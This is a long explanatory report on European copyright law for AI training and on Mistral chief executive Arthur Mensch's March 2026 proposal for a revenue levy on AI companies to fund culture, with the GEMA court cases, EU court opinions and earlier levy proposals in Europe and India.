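# The European AI content levy proposed by Mistral's Arthur Mensch

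## How European copyright law treats AI training

On 20 March 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, proposed in the Financial Times that all companies selling AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, pay a share of their revenue into a fund for culture. In return, they would get protection from copyright claims over training on material accessible on the web. The value of this deal depends on what the companies already owe, which European courts have only begun to determine.

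### The copies made in training

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over certain acts, the most basic of which is copying. The EU's 2001 copyright directive, usually called the InfoSoc Directive, defines copying broadly, covering whole or partial, temporary or permanent, and direct or indirect copies made by any means. Reading is not one of the controlled acts, so a person can learn from every novel in a library without permission or payment. But a company that has to copy those novels before a computer can process them needs either permission or an exception in the law.

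Training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, involves copying at several stages. A program called a crawler downloads web pages, which is known as scraping, and each download is a copy. Engineers then clean the downloads, remove duplicates and assemble the rest into a dataset. They sometimes publish the dataset, and everyone who downloads it makes another copy. During training, the computer loads the text in small batches and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, until the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The copies in each batch count too, even though they are temporary. Mogens Jensen, a Danish politician, goes through these stages in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026), his report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate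 from the EU. He concludes that the copies need authorisation from the rights holder (the author, performer, publisher or producer who owns the copyright or a related right) unless an exception covers them.

After training, only the model's parameters remain, and lawyers disagree about whether these can contain copies of the training material. The parameters mostly hold general patterns of language, but a model can also retain particular passages closely enough to reproduce them on request, which is known as memorisation. A song lyric that appears on thousands of web pages is a likely candidate. If a memorised lyric counts as a copy inside the model, anyone who stores or distributes the model is also copying the lyric.

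Some experts disagree. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they hold that the information is scattered through the model in tiny pieces and comes together only when a user's prompt calls for it. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, go further and argue that training itself is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. Google funded their study, and they grant that more evidence about the technical steps would help. They may well be right about the parameters, but their argument hardly applies to the scraped files, since a dataset on a disk is a copy in the ordinary sense of the word. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written to advise the EU Court of Justice in its first case on generative AI, likewise concludes that using works for training involves reproducing them.

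### The text and data mining exception

The argument in Europe is mostly about exceptions to copyright. The 2019 Copyright Directive contains two for "text and data mining", which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research, and rights holders cannot forbid it. Article 4, the one that matters to companies, lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, commercial or not, if the works are lawfully accessible and the rights holder has not opted out. To opt out, the rights holder must expressly reserve the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in a machine-readable form. The directive does not provide for payment under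 either article.

EU legislators wrote these rules before generative AI arrived, and Jensen considers them ill-suited from the start. He also points to the "three-step test" in the InfoSoc Directive as a further legal obstacle. Under that test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. A system that writes advertising jingles for people who used to pay composers seems, on its face, to raise a problem under the second step. In his draft resolution, Jensen therefore asks governments to declare that the exceptions do not apply to AI training.

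Szpunar disagrees, finding that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. The Court's press release, CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), gives his conclusion as a general rule that the exception allows the free use of protected works to train a large language model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives this reading some support. The Amsterdam law professor Martin Senftleben explains in a chapter of Arezzo (2026), *Navigating the (Legal) Challenges of the Artificial Intelligence Era*, that legislators confirmed in the Act that the Article 4 opt-out is the way for owners to keep their works out of training. That would have been odd if Article 4 did not apply to training.

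If Szpunar is right, a company owes nothing for copying lawfully accessible pages whose rights holders have not opted out. Any bargaining power rights holders have under Article 4 therefore depends on whether the opt-out works.

### Why opting out works badly

The usual tool is robots.txt, a small text file in which a website's owner lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that lets site owners refuse Google in particular. He would even accept a sentence in a site's terms of use, provided that current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Rights holders would therefore not have to guess the one correct form, but a company and a publisher could later disagree about what a crawler should have been able to interpret.

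There is no agreed standard for reserving rights under Article 4. Jensen, a politician who wants AI training taken out of the exception, objects that the article gives no clear guidance on how to make a reservation or on what "lawfully accessible" means. In *The Battle for Data* (2026), a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, the academic Biga defends the opt-out as a reasonable compromise between free mining and a duty to license every item. But he also says it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid. The fault is probably real, since both identify it despite their opposing positions. Cornelißen reports that by November 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had said they would respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, though this promise covers only those three companies and only training. Several schemes put forward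 that autumn would change the opt-out itself.

Even a common signal would not apply to every copy of a copyrighted work, because robots.txt covers only one website and the work may also appear on others.

Suppose a publisher sells a novel as an e-book from its own site and has correctly set up the reservation there, so crawlers that comply with it stay away. The novel is also in a shadow library, a site that offers pirated books for download. Someone has pasted six chapters into a discussion forum, and a few fans quote it at length on their blogs. The publisher cannot edit the robots.txt file on any of those other sites, and the forum's file may allow all crawlers.

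The law gives the novelist some help. Cornelißen reports that, on Szpunar's reading, companies may not harvest obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or break through technical protection measures. On paper, that covers the copy in the shadow library. The copy on the forum is harder to deal with because nothing about the forum is obviously illegal, and a crawler can't easily tell that the third page of a thread is chapter twelve of a protected novel. Her lawyer could argue that the reservation applies to the novel wherever it appears. That may be right, but to comply, a company would need a register of reserved works and a way to recognise them in scraped text. The novelist also has to discover the copying. And if the company trained its model in 2024 and the publisher opted out in 2025, the opt-out does not remove the book from the model.

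### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

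Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could fine providers only from 2 August 2026. Until then, a provider that ignored the rules risked complaints and bad press. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The summary is supposed to help rights holders such as the novelist find out whether AI companies used their work. Cornelißen notes that Szpunar refers to it when he considers how rights holders could check whether companies respect their opt-outs. Rights holders have little faith in it. Jensen recounts that News Media Europe, a publishers' association, called the Commission's template for the summary "alarmingly superficial". The association wanted companies to disclose every scraped domain, list licensed and unlicensed datasets separately, and answer rights holders' questions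 under a binding right with deadlines and penalties. On 30 July 2025 a broad coalition of rights holders called the Commission's implementing measures a "missed opportunity". Most of the large AI companies accepted those measures, though Meta notably did not.

The publishers have a point, but even the full list of domains they want would help the novelist little. She might learn from it that a crawler had visited the forum, but she would still have to show that her chapters were there that day and were not removed when the data was cleaned. The Commission enforces these duties, and they do not entitle authors to money.

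### Training in one country, selling in another

Copyright is territorial, so French law governs copying in France and American law governs copying in the United States, where many of the best-known models come from. Where EU law has Article 4, American law has fair use, a defence that judges weigh case by case and that courts have begun to apply to AI training. On the orthodox view, a company can scrape and train in Virginia, then sell access to the finished model in Paris, without facing a French copyright claim over the training copies.

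EU legislators anticipated this. Senftleben explains that the AI Act bars AI systems from the EU market if their developers did not follow EU copyright policy, including opt-outs, during training, wherever the training took place. The aim is a "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies follow EU rules everywhere because they want to sell in Europe. The Commission can enforce this market-entry condition against the provider, but the condition does not make a copy in Virginia an infringement of French copyright, so it gives a French author no grounds to sue.

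Senftleben doubts the policy for another reason. He expects that requiring companies to clear rights and pay before they may lawfully train would impede AI development. He would instead require payment when finished systems are sold. A charge on European sales, like Mensch's levy on European revenue, also avoids the need to establish where the training happened.

### GEMA's two cases in Munich

The Munich Regional Court has considered some of these questions in two cases over songs and real AI models, and GEMA won both. GEMA is the German collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers. It licenses their works, collects the money and distributes it.

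In the first case, against OpenAI, GEMA argued that the company's language models had memorised song lyrics by nine German authors and reproduced them without permission. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court ruled that the models had used the lyrics unlawfully. The court sided with GEMA despite the view that models store only scattered probabilities. OpenAI appealed, and the case is now before the higher court in Munich.

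The second, against the American company Suno, whose system generates music on request, went further. GEMA filed its claim on 21 January 2025 over six works and relied only on the compositions, not the sound recordings, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, lists the songs: "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the works directly but conceded during the proceedings that it had used "Forever Young", among others, in development.

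According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's own prompts, so Suno was not responsible for them. It also argued that fair use justified the training and that a German court had no jurisdiction to assess this. To the extent that German law applied, Suno argued that there was no relevant act of use or, alternatively, that the text and data mining exception covered it.

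On 31 July 2026 the court rejected most of this. It held that storing the songs in the model infringed the right of reproduction and that delivering them to users infringed the right to make works available to the public. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the text and data mining exception did not cover the memorisation the judges found.

The court also judged the training in the United States. It held that a special rule for collecting societies gave it jurisdiction, and it applied American law. Two American courts had already found AI training to be fair use, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Munich court distinguished both cases because the training data in them had not reached users through the outputs to any substantial extent. Suno's outputs, by contrast, largely matched the songs in melody, harmony and rhythm, according to GEMA's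 *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, stop storing them in the model and stop offering that model in Germany. The penalty is 250,000 euros per breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. The court also found Suno liable for damages, but the amount is still undecided. It is unclear whether an American court would help enforce a German order about computers in the United States.

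Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the Munich decision as the first European ruling that training wholly outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. That summary is fair but easy to overread. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that the judges dealt with memorisation in Germany and applied American law to the copies made in training. They did not extend German copyright law to acts in the United States. An individual songwriter, who cannot rely on the special rule for collecting societies, might be unable to bring an American-law claim before a Munich court.

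GEMA, a party to the case, says the court confirmed that AI providers need its licences even under US law. But the judgment is from a court of first instance and concerns six songs that the defendant's system output to its users. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final.

### *Like Company v Google*

A ruling that binds the whole EU can come only from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and as of early December 2026 there is none. The case before it is *Like Company v Google*. The Grand Chamber, the Court's formation for important cases, held its hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, Google's lawyers. Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. An advocate general proposes a solution and the judges are free to reject it; they have begun deliberating and have set no date. (Reed Smith's summer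 note expected a ruling in September, which did not come.)

Like Company runs Hungarian web portals funded by advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that a singer named Kozsó dreamed of bringing dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways, EU court*, the answer described a 25-metre pool and the worries of local critics, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued, claiming that Google had used its articles both for training and in answers. It relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right in the 2019 directive over the online use of press publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

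The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two of them about training. Szpunar advises the Court to refuse those two as hypothetical. He finds nothing to show that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he adds that training a model is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still answers both questions for completeness, saying that the text and data mining exception generally covers training. He warns that some of these answers are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

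The most important statement so far on AI training in EU law is an aside in a non-binding opinion. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had already urged the judges to be careful with a reference whose facts it found unclear. The judges could easily decide the case without addressing training.

Szpunar is firmer about the chatbot's answers. Facts are free to use, but a provider may infringe the publisher's right if its chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet that test.

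Szpunar's and the Munich judges' positions on the exception are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. Article 4 could permit copying songs to analyse them without permitting providers to keep them in a form the model can reproduce. If the Court of Justice takes roughly this view, providers will owe nothing for most ordinary training in Europe, but they will still face claims over memorised works, pirated sources and missed opt-outs. A liability shield would protect them from that remaining risk, and nobody can yet say how large it is.

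### Four ways to pay

Suppose Europe decides that the novelist should get some money. It could reach her in four quite different ways.

A writer's publisher could negotiate a licence, which is permission for a stated use, usually at an agreed price. Either side can refuse a deal, and Advocate General Szpunar treats that freedom as essential in his opinion on a Belgian law about online platforms, which the Court summarised in CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). In his view, a state may supervise talks between press publishers and platforms and make the platforms hand over the information needed to work out a price, but the publisher must be able to refuse permission and both parties must remain free not to sign. Individual licences suit a large publisher with a large catalogue but are close to useless for a poet with two slim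 books, because no AI provider will negotiate with her.

Writers who cannot easily negotiate alone usually turn to collective licensing. They mandate a collecting society, which licenses its whole repertoire under one contract and divides the proceeds. The society's bargaining power depends on its ability to refuse a licence, which GEMA went to court in Munich to defend. If Article 4 covers AI training, a society whose members have not opted out has very little power to refuse.

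A remuneration right entitles an author to payment, normally through a collecting society, for a use she cannot forbid. The Belgian law gives a version of this right to authors and performers who have signed their exclusive rights over to a producer. The producer still decides whether streaming services and content-sharing platforms may use the work, but the authors and performers keep a right to payment directly from those companies, which they cannot waive or transfer. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify, Meta and the big record companies are contesting the law. On 19 November 2026 Szpunar advised that EU law does not in principle rule out separating the right to be paid from the right to authorise. However, he found some of the Belgian details incompatible with the freedom to provide services, and he would require that rights holders stay able to authorise a use free of charge.

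With a tax, the provider pays because the legislature requires it, whether or not a particular novelist's book was in a dataset, and the novelist has no claim against anyone. Politicians or a fund's board decide where the money goes, so she might get a grant for her next novel, or the money might go to a film festival. Paying the tax does not make copying lawful unless the legislature also changes the copyright rules, so a company that had paid in full could still lose a copyright case to GEMA. The liability shield in Mensch's proposal therefore needs its own legal basis, whatever form the payment takes.

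## Levies on copying and the first proposals for an AI levy, to 2025

Both parts of Mensch's proposal had precedents by March 2026. Germany has charged manufacturers for copying that nobody can police since 1965, and France has funded its films by taxing the companies that show them since the 1940s. By the end of 2025, several scholars, a start-up association and an Indian government committee had proposed applying one or the other of these ideas to AI.

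### The private copying levy

In the 1950s, tape recorders let German households record music from the radio. The Federal Court of Justice agreed with GEMA in 1955 that they needed permission, but GEMA had no way to find out who was recording what. When it tried to get the names of people who bought recorders, the court refused in 1964 because checking on those people would have meant intruding on their homes. The Copyright Act of 1965 allowed Germans to copy for private use without asking and required the makers of the recorders to pay rights holders up to 5% of their sales revenue.

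Most EU countries now have some form of private copying levy. The InfoSoc Directive lets them permit private copying only if rights holders receive "fair compensation", which in principle the person making the copy owes. The EU Court of Justice lets countries charge the companies that supply copying devices instead, because individual copiers are hard to identify and each copy may do too little harm to be worth billing for (Senftleben, *Win-Win*, 2025).

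France adopted its levy in 1985. A manufacturer or importer pays a fixed sum on every phone, tablet, memory stick or external drive it puts on the French market, and the sum rises with storage capacity. For years it was 14 euros, before VAT, on a new smartphone with more than 64 gigabytes. The buyer normally pays it as part of the price.

A commission sets the rates, using surveys of how much protected material people copy onto each kind of device. Rights holders have twelve of the 24 seats, manufacturers and importers have six, and consumers have six, under a chair who represents the state. Manufacturers have long complained, fairly, that the people who receive the money hold half the votes on the rates, and whoever sets a rate for AI will face the same complaint.

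A joint body called Copie France collects the money and passes it to the collecting societies. For music, the law gives half to songwriters and composers, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers. Nobody records what each person copies, so each society estimates its members' shares from surveys, sales figures and broadcast logs.

French law requires the societies to spend 25% of the levy on new work, live performance, artists' training and arts education instead of distributing it to individuals. The societies choose the projects. The levy raised roughly 250 to 300 million euros a year in the early 2020s, so some 60 to 75 million a year went to projects such as festivals and workshops. Austrian law set the share at half. Amazon challenged the Austrian levy, and in 2013 the Court of Justice accepted this arrangement on the condition that the funds actually benefit the people the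 levy compensates and are open to foreigners.

So a songwriter whose music people copy a great deal may see part of her compensation go to somebody else's concert. She can't forbid the copying either, but the levy gives her some money for copying that would have happened anyway and paid her nothing.

### How France pays for its films

French cinema funding is even less tied to the use of any particular work. Earmarked taxes finance a support fund run by the national cinema agency, the CNC. Cinemas pay 10.72% of the price of each ticket, and television companies pay a share of their revenue. The tax on video and streaming services has covered those based abroad, such as Netflix, since 2018, and has been set at 5.15% of French revenue since 2020. Together, the taxes raise roughly 700 million euros a year.

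French cinemas pay the same tax on tickets for Hollywood and French films, but Hollywood studios get nothing from the fund. The CNC credits the producers of qualifying French films according to how well those films did, and producers have to spend the credit on making another film. Committees award other grants after reading applications, so a first-time director with a good script can also get money. Box office therefore affects part of the payout, but the money is meant to finance new films rather than pay for past showings.

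Paying the tax does not give a cinema the right to screen films, so an AI levy modelled on the CNC would need another source for its liability shield. The obvious one is the private copying exception.

### Charging for what AI systems produce

Senftleben published a first version of his AI levy in 2022. The levy is output-based, triggered by what a system generates regardless of its training data.

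Senftleben borrows the mechanism from radio. Under EU law, performers and record producers cannot forbid a station to play a commercial record, but they are entitled to share a "single equitable remuneration" from the station. He rewrites that clause for AI so that the provider of a generative system would pay if the system's literary or artistic output could substitute for a human author's work. The money would go to the social and cultural funds of collecting societies, and rights holders could not refuse.

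The levy would apply to any system that can generally produce things that resemble human works, so nobody would need to examine each output. Senftleben suggests testing this by asking whether the output would be original enough for copyright if a person had made it. Almost any chatbot would meet that standard, since almost any can write a passable sonnet.

The provider would then owe a share of its revenue from supplying generative AI "in the literary and artistic field". He sets no rate, and the base is vague. A company that sells a general chatbot would have to pay something under the sonnet test, but the test doesn't establish which part of its revenue counts. Much of that revenue comes from customers who use the chatbot to sort invoices or analyse sales figures.

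Senftleben has practical reasons for not restricting training. A developer training a model has large costs and no income from it yet. If it must also find every opt-out, document its sources and buy licences before it starts, he expects it to deal only with the owners of the biggest catalogues, or to avoid European material. The models would then learn mainstream culture and produce more of it. Under his plan, developers could train on everything, with no opt-outs and no fees, and would start paying once they had something to sell. A company that sells in ten countries would have to pay in each of them, but would have income there too.

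He also wants the levy to make machine-made content more expensive. A provider could offer a free tool only if it covered the charge itself, and a legislature could in theory set the rate high enough to cancel out AI's cost advantage over human authors. This conflicts with his other aim, because a charge large enough to make a human illustrator competitive with an image generator would discourage AI development much more than a few licensing negotiations would.

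It is also legally unclear why anyone should be owed money for a generated jingle, which may contain nothing that belongs to anybody because copyright does not protect styles. One of Senftleben's answers comes from the German scholar Adolf Dietz, who argued in 1990 that companies profiting from the works of dead authors should pay living authors, through a right held by the "community of authors". The German government had included a scheme of this kind in its draft of the 1965 Copyright Act, the law that created the tape recorder levy, but the legislature dropped it.

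His other answer is that the payment is delayed compensation for training. AI systems can imitate human work only because human work went into them at some stage. Under private copying law, manufacturers already pay before buyers have copied anything, so he sees nothing odd in AI providers paying some time after training. This seems the better answer because it connects the payment to the provider's own use of protected works. But if Advocate General Szpunar is right about Article 4, most training in Europe currently creates no obligation to pay, so a legislature would have to create that obligation first.

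Because training data contains billions of works, the American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson expects administration to use up much of the revenue from collective schemes, leaving individual authors with very little. If many countries adopted such schemes, she adds, the combined cost might make AI development unaffordable, especially for smaller companies. Senftleben replies that he never meant to price each work. Collecting societies could divide the money by genre, perhaps using data on what users ask for in their prompts, and pay it out with the sums they already distribute. A large part could go to cultural funds.

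That is a reasonable answer on administrative costs. He more or less concedes that individual authors would receive little money directly, though a novelist might find it easier to get a grant under his scheme.

Senftleben discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Christophe Geiger, Vincenzo Iaia and Giancarlo Frosio, who also want a flat payment in place of permission but would apply it to training. In *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*, Jacques and Flynn (2024) proposed an "AI-royalty fund" for musicians under a national collective body. Farchy and Blain (2025), in *Rémunération des contenus culturels utilisés par les systèmes d'IA*, describe a 2024 proposal from France Digitale, an association of French start-ups. Under this proposal, AI companies could use anything freely accessible on the web and would pay compensation for it, while content behind a barrier would stay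 under ordinary copyright. Mensch proposed a very similar arrangement about two years later.

### Who contributed to the training data

Open Future, a European think tank that works on openly shared knowledge, published the white paper *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) on 30 June 2025. The white paper called for a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. Creators and rights holders would get some of the proceeds, and the rest would support public broadcasters, libraries, museums and archives, open platforms, and "Public AI", meaning publicly funded AI systems that serve the public interest. Most of the other plans assume that the money belongs with authors, performers and their publishers.

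Keller gave his reasons more fully in a 2026 essay for Bot Populi. AI companies trained their models on the whole open web, and much of it has no owner who expects a fee, including public domain books, government data, open-access research, Wikipedia, and decades of material that people posted for each other's benefit. A levy paid out only through collecting societies, he argues, would move money around within the commercial information business and leave everyone else uncompensated. He would therefore fund institutions rather than try to trace contributions to individuals.

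This is hard to dispute as a description of training data, which includes songs by GEMA's members but also encyclopaedia articles and forum threads by other people. Still, it would be awkward to say to a novelist who believes that an AI company took her book. Her complaint helps to create the levy, but she then has to compete for the proceeds with a national archive and a public computing centre. Keller acknowledges that deciding who counts as a contributor requires political choices. He also says that building public AI would cost more than the levy could raise, which suggests that the novelist's rivals could spend almost any amount they received.

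Like Senftleben, Keller would apply the levy once a company puts a commercial service on the market, because by then there is some value to measure. He leaves the rate and the exact base to further modelling. Research and open-source development would be exempt, so a company would owe nothing for giving a model away but would pay when it sold a service built on it.

Open Future's levy would not depend on anyone's consent, but its paper *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* pairs the levy with a guaranteed right for individual creators to opt out of training. Keller would also let publishers set conditions when a chatbot fetches a current article to answer a question, and he accepts that licensing may work better for music and film. The think tank returned to the subject in November 2026, by which time it had several competitors.

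### The French case for keeping consent

In April 2024 the French culture minister asked the CSPLA, the council that advises the ministry on copyright, to study how AI companies might pay for cultural content. One team looked at the law and another at the economics.

The lawyers presented their findings on 23 June 2025 and rejected every option that would impose a deal on rights holders who had not chosen it. In *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) ranked the options by how much say they leave the rights holder, from individual licences to an exception with compensation, like the one for private copying. Under their proposal, AI providers would pay the rights holders who agreed to license, either directly or through a collecting society of their choice, and anyone could refuse. The parties would negotiate the price,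 normally as a share of revenue, or as a flat fee where that was more useful.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier argue that private copying is a special case. People have a right to a private life, so the law cannot let a record company check what they do with their own copies at home, and the harm from such copying is limited. Library lending is also justified, because it gives the public access to culture. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier find no comparable justification for an AI exception, whose purpose would be to help companies build a business. They write that the law never replaces consent with payment for that purpose, and that European judges might strike down such a scheme as a disproportionate attack on property.

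The contrast with private copying is a good one, but "never" is too strong. Commercial radio stations play records without asking the performers or producers, under the rule that Senftleben took as his model. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier could reply that EU legislators wrote that rule expressly, and for one well-defined use. They insist that only the EU, and not France alone, could create a compensated exception for AI, but that argument is about who may pass such a law, not whether it would be a bad idea.

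They also object that flat payments would be the same for works in low and high demand, and that an author could no longer object to output "in the style of" her books. Above all, they think a compulsory scheme would destroy the licensing market just as it was getting started. A study for the European Parliament, which circulated that same month and which they cite, disagreed. It called individual licensing unworkable at the scale of AI training and recommended a new EU exception, with a right to payment that authors could not waive.

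The economists Farchy and Blain report findings about the market that weaken the lawyers' case. They write that when French rights holders asked AI companies to negotiate, the companies generally refused. Some said they had not used the works but offered no proof, and others pointed out that they had trained their models outside the EU. Opting out did not help much either, because a company could respond by removing the works, which left nothing to negotiate.

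The existing deals mostly supplied fresh material for a chatbot's answers. Mistral's January 2025 agreement with the news agency AFP specifies that Mistral will not train its models on AFP's stories. Farchy and Blain also doubt that deals will spread far, because they see little reason for OpenAI to pay a second newspaper in a country for similar news once it has signed a well-known one.

Because rights holders were bargaining from a weak position, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier proposed making it easier for them to sue. If there were serious signs that a provider had used a work, a court would presume that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise. The signs could include a crawler's visit to the page, similar protected content in a public training dataset, or system output that resembled the work. This presumption became the core of the Darcos bill in the French Senate.

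Farchy and Blain had reservations about compulsory payments. They reported that press and music companies worried that uniform treatment would lower the value of the most sought-after content. Film producers told them that compensation arriving after a film's release does not help finance it. They also recalled the "global licence", a flat-rate scheme for online file sharing that France debated and rejected about twenty years earlier. They thought it would have made it much harder for legal download and streaming services to develop. They preferred a voluntary marketplace where AI companies could find works, permissions and prices in one place.

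But because licensing was spreading so slowly, the economists would not rule out compulsory payment in the future. They also listed options "to explore" outside copyright, including earmarked taxes on turnover like those that finance the CNC's fund. Such a tax could operate alongside consent, unlike the levy the lawyers had rejected, which would have replaced it.

### India's compulsory licence

India's industry department went much further than anyone in Europe. On 8 December 2025 it published "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", a working paper by a committee it had set up that April. According to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the committee rejected a text and data mining exception for commercial use. It proposed to give AI developers a right to train on every copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, in exchange for royalties.

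Rights holders could not opt out. IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a summary from an EU advice service, explains that a developer would owe nothing until it commercialised its system. The developer would then pay a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. This body would pay creators, including those who belong to no collecting society. Developers would also have to file a form describing their training data.

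A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and courts could review them, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the plan also includes retrospective royalties, so companies would have to pay for earlier training.

The strangest feature of India's proposal is that it would charge AI companies on their worldwide revenue. If fifty countries each took 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, the company would lose half its revenue. Many countries could adopt a levy on local sales, such as Mensch's charge on European revenue, without charging the same revenue twice. Companies might accept India's charge because its market is large, but the scheme works only as long as few other countries copy it.

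The plan drew objections from opposite directions. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from it. Keller welcomed collecting money from commercial use rather than at the moment of training, but he complained that the proceeds would go only to copyright owners and not to everyone else who had contributed to the open web.

Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025, an official said the government was working to change copyright law within three years, according to *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). The department extended its consultation to 6 February 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights* reported that a second paper, on whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted, would follow in about two months. By 4 October 2026, the committee had fallen silent and had not yet prepared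 that paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Meanwhile, the news agency ANI had sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court. Justice Amit Bansal gave the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright, the question that the compulsory licence was supposed to settle. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the decision a "narrow escape" for OpenAI.

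## What Mensch proposed in March 2026

Mensch's company would have to pay the levy he proposed, unlike the scholars, think tanks and officials behind most of the earlier plans for an AI levy. Mistral also had an immediate reason to want protection from copyright claims, because journalists had accused it a month earlier of training on famous books.

### Mistral and the Mediapart investigation

Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. They had worked for large American technology companies and believed that a few firms were about to control the market for AI. Mensch gave this account under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

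Mistral's first model was open-weight, meaning that the company published its parameters so anyone could download it, alter it and run it anywhere. Mistral still releases open models, but it makes its money from large companies and public bodies. Some pay Mistral to run models for them, for example at one euro per million input tokens and three euros per million output tokens. A token is a few letters of a word or a few pixels of an image. Others pay for a licence to run Mistral's software on their own computers and for help adapting it. Customers include BNP Paribas, Stellantis and the French employment agency. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral earned about 75% of its revenue in Europe, including 30% in France, and that its consumer business was not significant.

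In March 2026 Mistral was valued at 11.7 billion euros, while its biggest American rivals were valued in the hundreds of billions. In September Samsung Electronics led a funding round that raised 3 billion euros and valued Mistral at more than 21 billion. According to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, no European technology company had ever completed a larger equity round. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) notes that the valuation had nearly doubled.

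In February 2026 the French news outlet Mediapart published an investigation alleging that Mistral had trained its model on copyrighted works, including "Harry Potter" and "The Little Prince". Mistral told the news agency AFP that it "respects the opt-out mechanisms and deploys safeguards" against including copyrighted material. It added that some of the works were hard to exclude completely because they were "especially popular and duplicated many times online".

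That explanation is believable, since a publisher's robots.txt file has no effect on copies elsewhere. But Mistral did not deny in its reply that the books were in the training data, and a rights holder's lawyer could use the reply against the company.

In *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, Torregano (2026) links the levy directly to these accusations. He compares it to the innovation fund Google created in 2013 under pressure from rights holders, which he regards as mainly defensive. The timing supports his view. But unlike Google, which set up its own fund, Mensch proposed a charge that all his competitors would also pay.

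### Mensch's diagnosis

Mensch argued in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that European copyright law fails both AI developers and creators. He wrote that American and Chinese companies train their models in their own countries under "permissive or non-existent copyright rules", partly on European material, while European developers work in a "fragmented legal environment" that puts them at a disadvantage.

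This is partly right. American judges have found AI training to be fair use in two cases. But Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. European law may also be more permissive than Mensch suggests, if Advocate General Szpunar is right about Article 4.

In testimony in May, Mensch complained that data protection law, copyright law and the AI Act all cover material on the internet but don't fully agree, and that each of the 27 member states has its own enforcement body. He said Mistral's compliance team had five people, which he called manageable for a company of its size, though he thought it would frighten off someone starting out. Five people in a workforce of a thousand is not a heavy cost, so the stronger part of his complaint is the risk of being sued under rules that no court has settled.

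Mensch also criticized the opt-out, calling it "unworkable in practice" because copyrighted works "continue to spread uncontrollably online". Mistral had made the same point in its answer to Mediapart, and Mensch now used it to criticize the law. The criticism is fair, and people with very different interests share it. Another possible response is a register of reserved works that providers would have to check, which would leave authors with the right to refuse, but Mensch preferred to change what companies owe.

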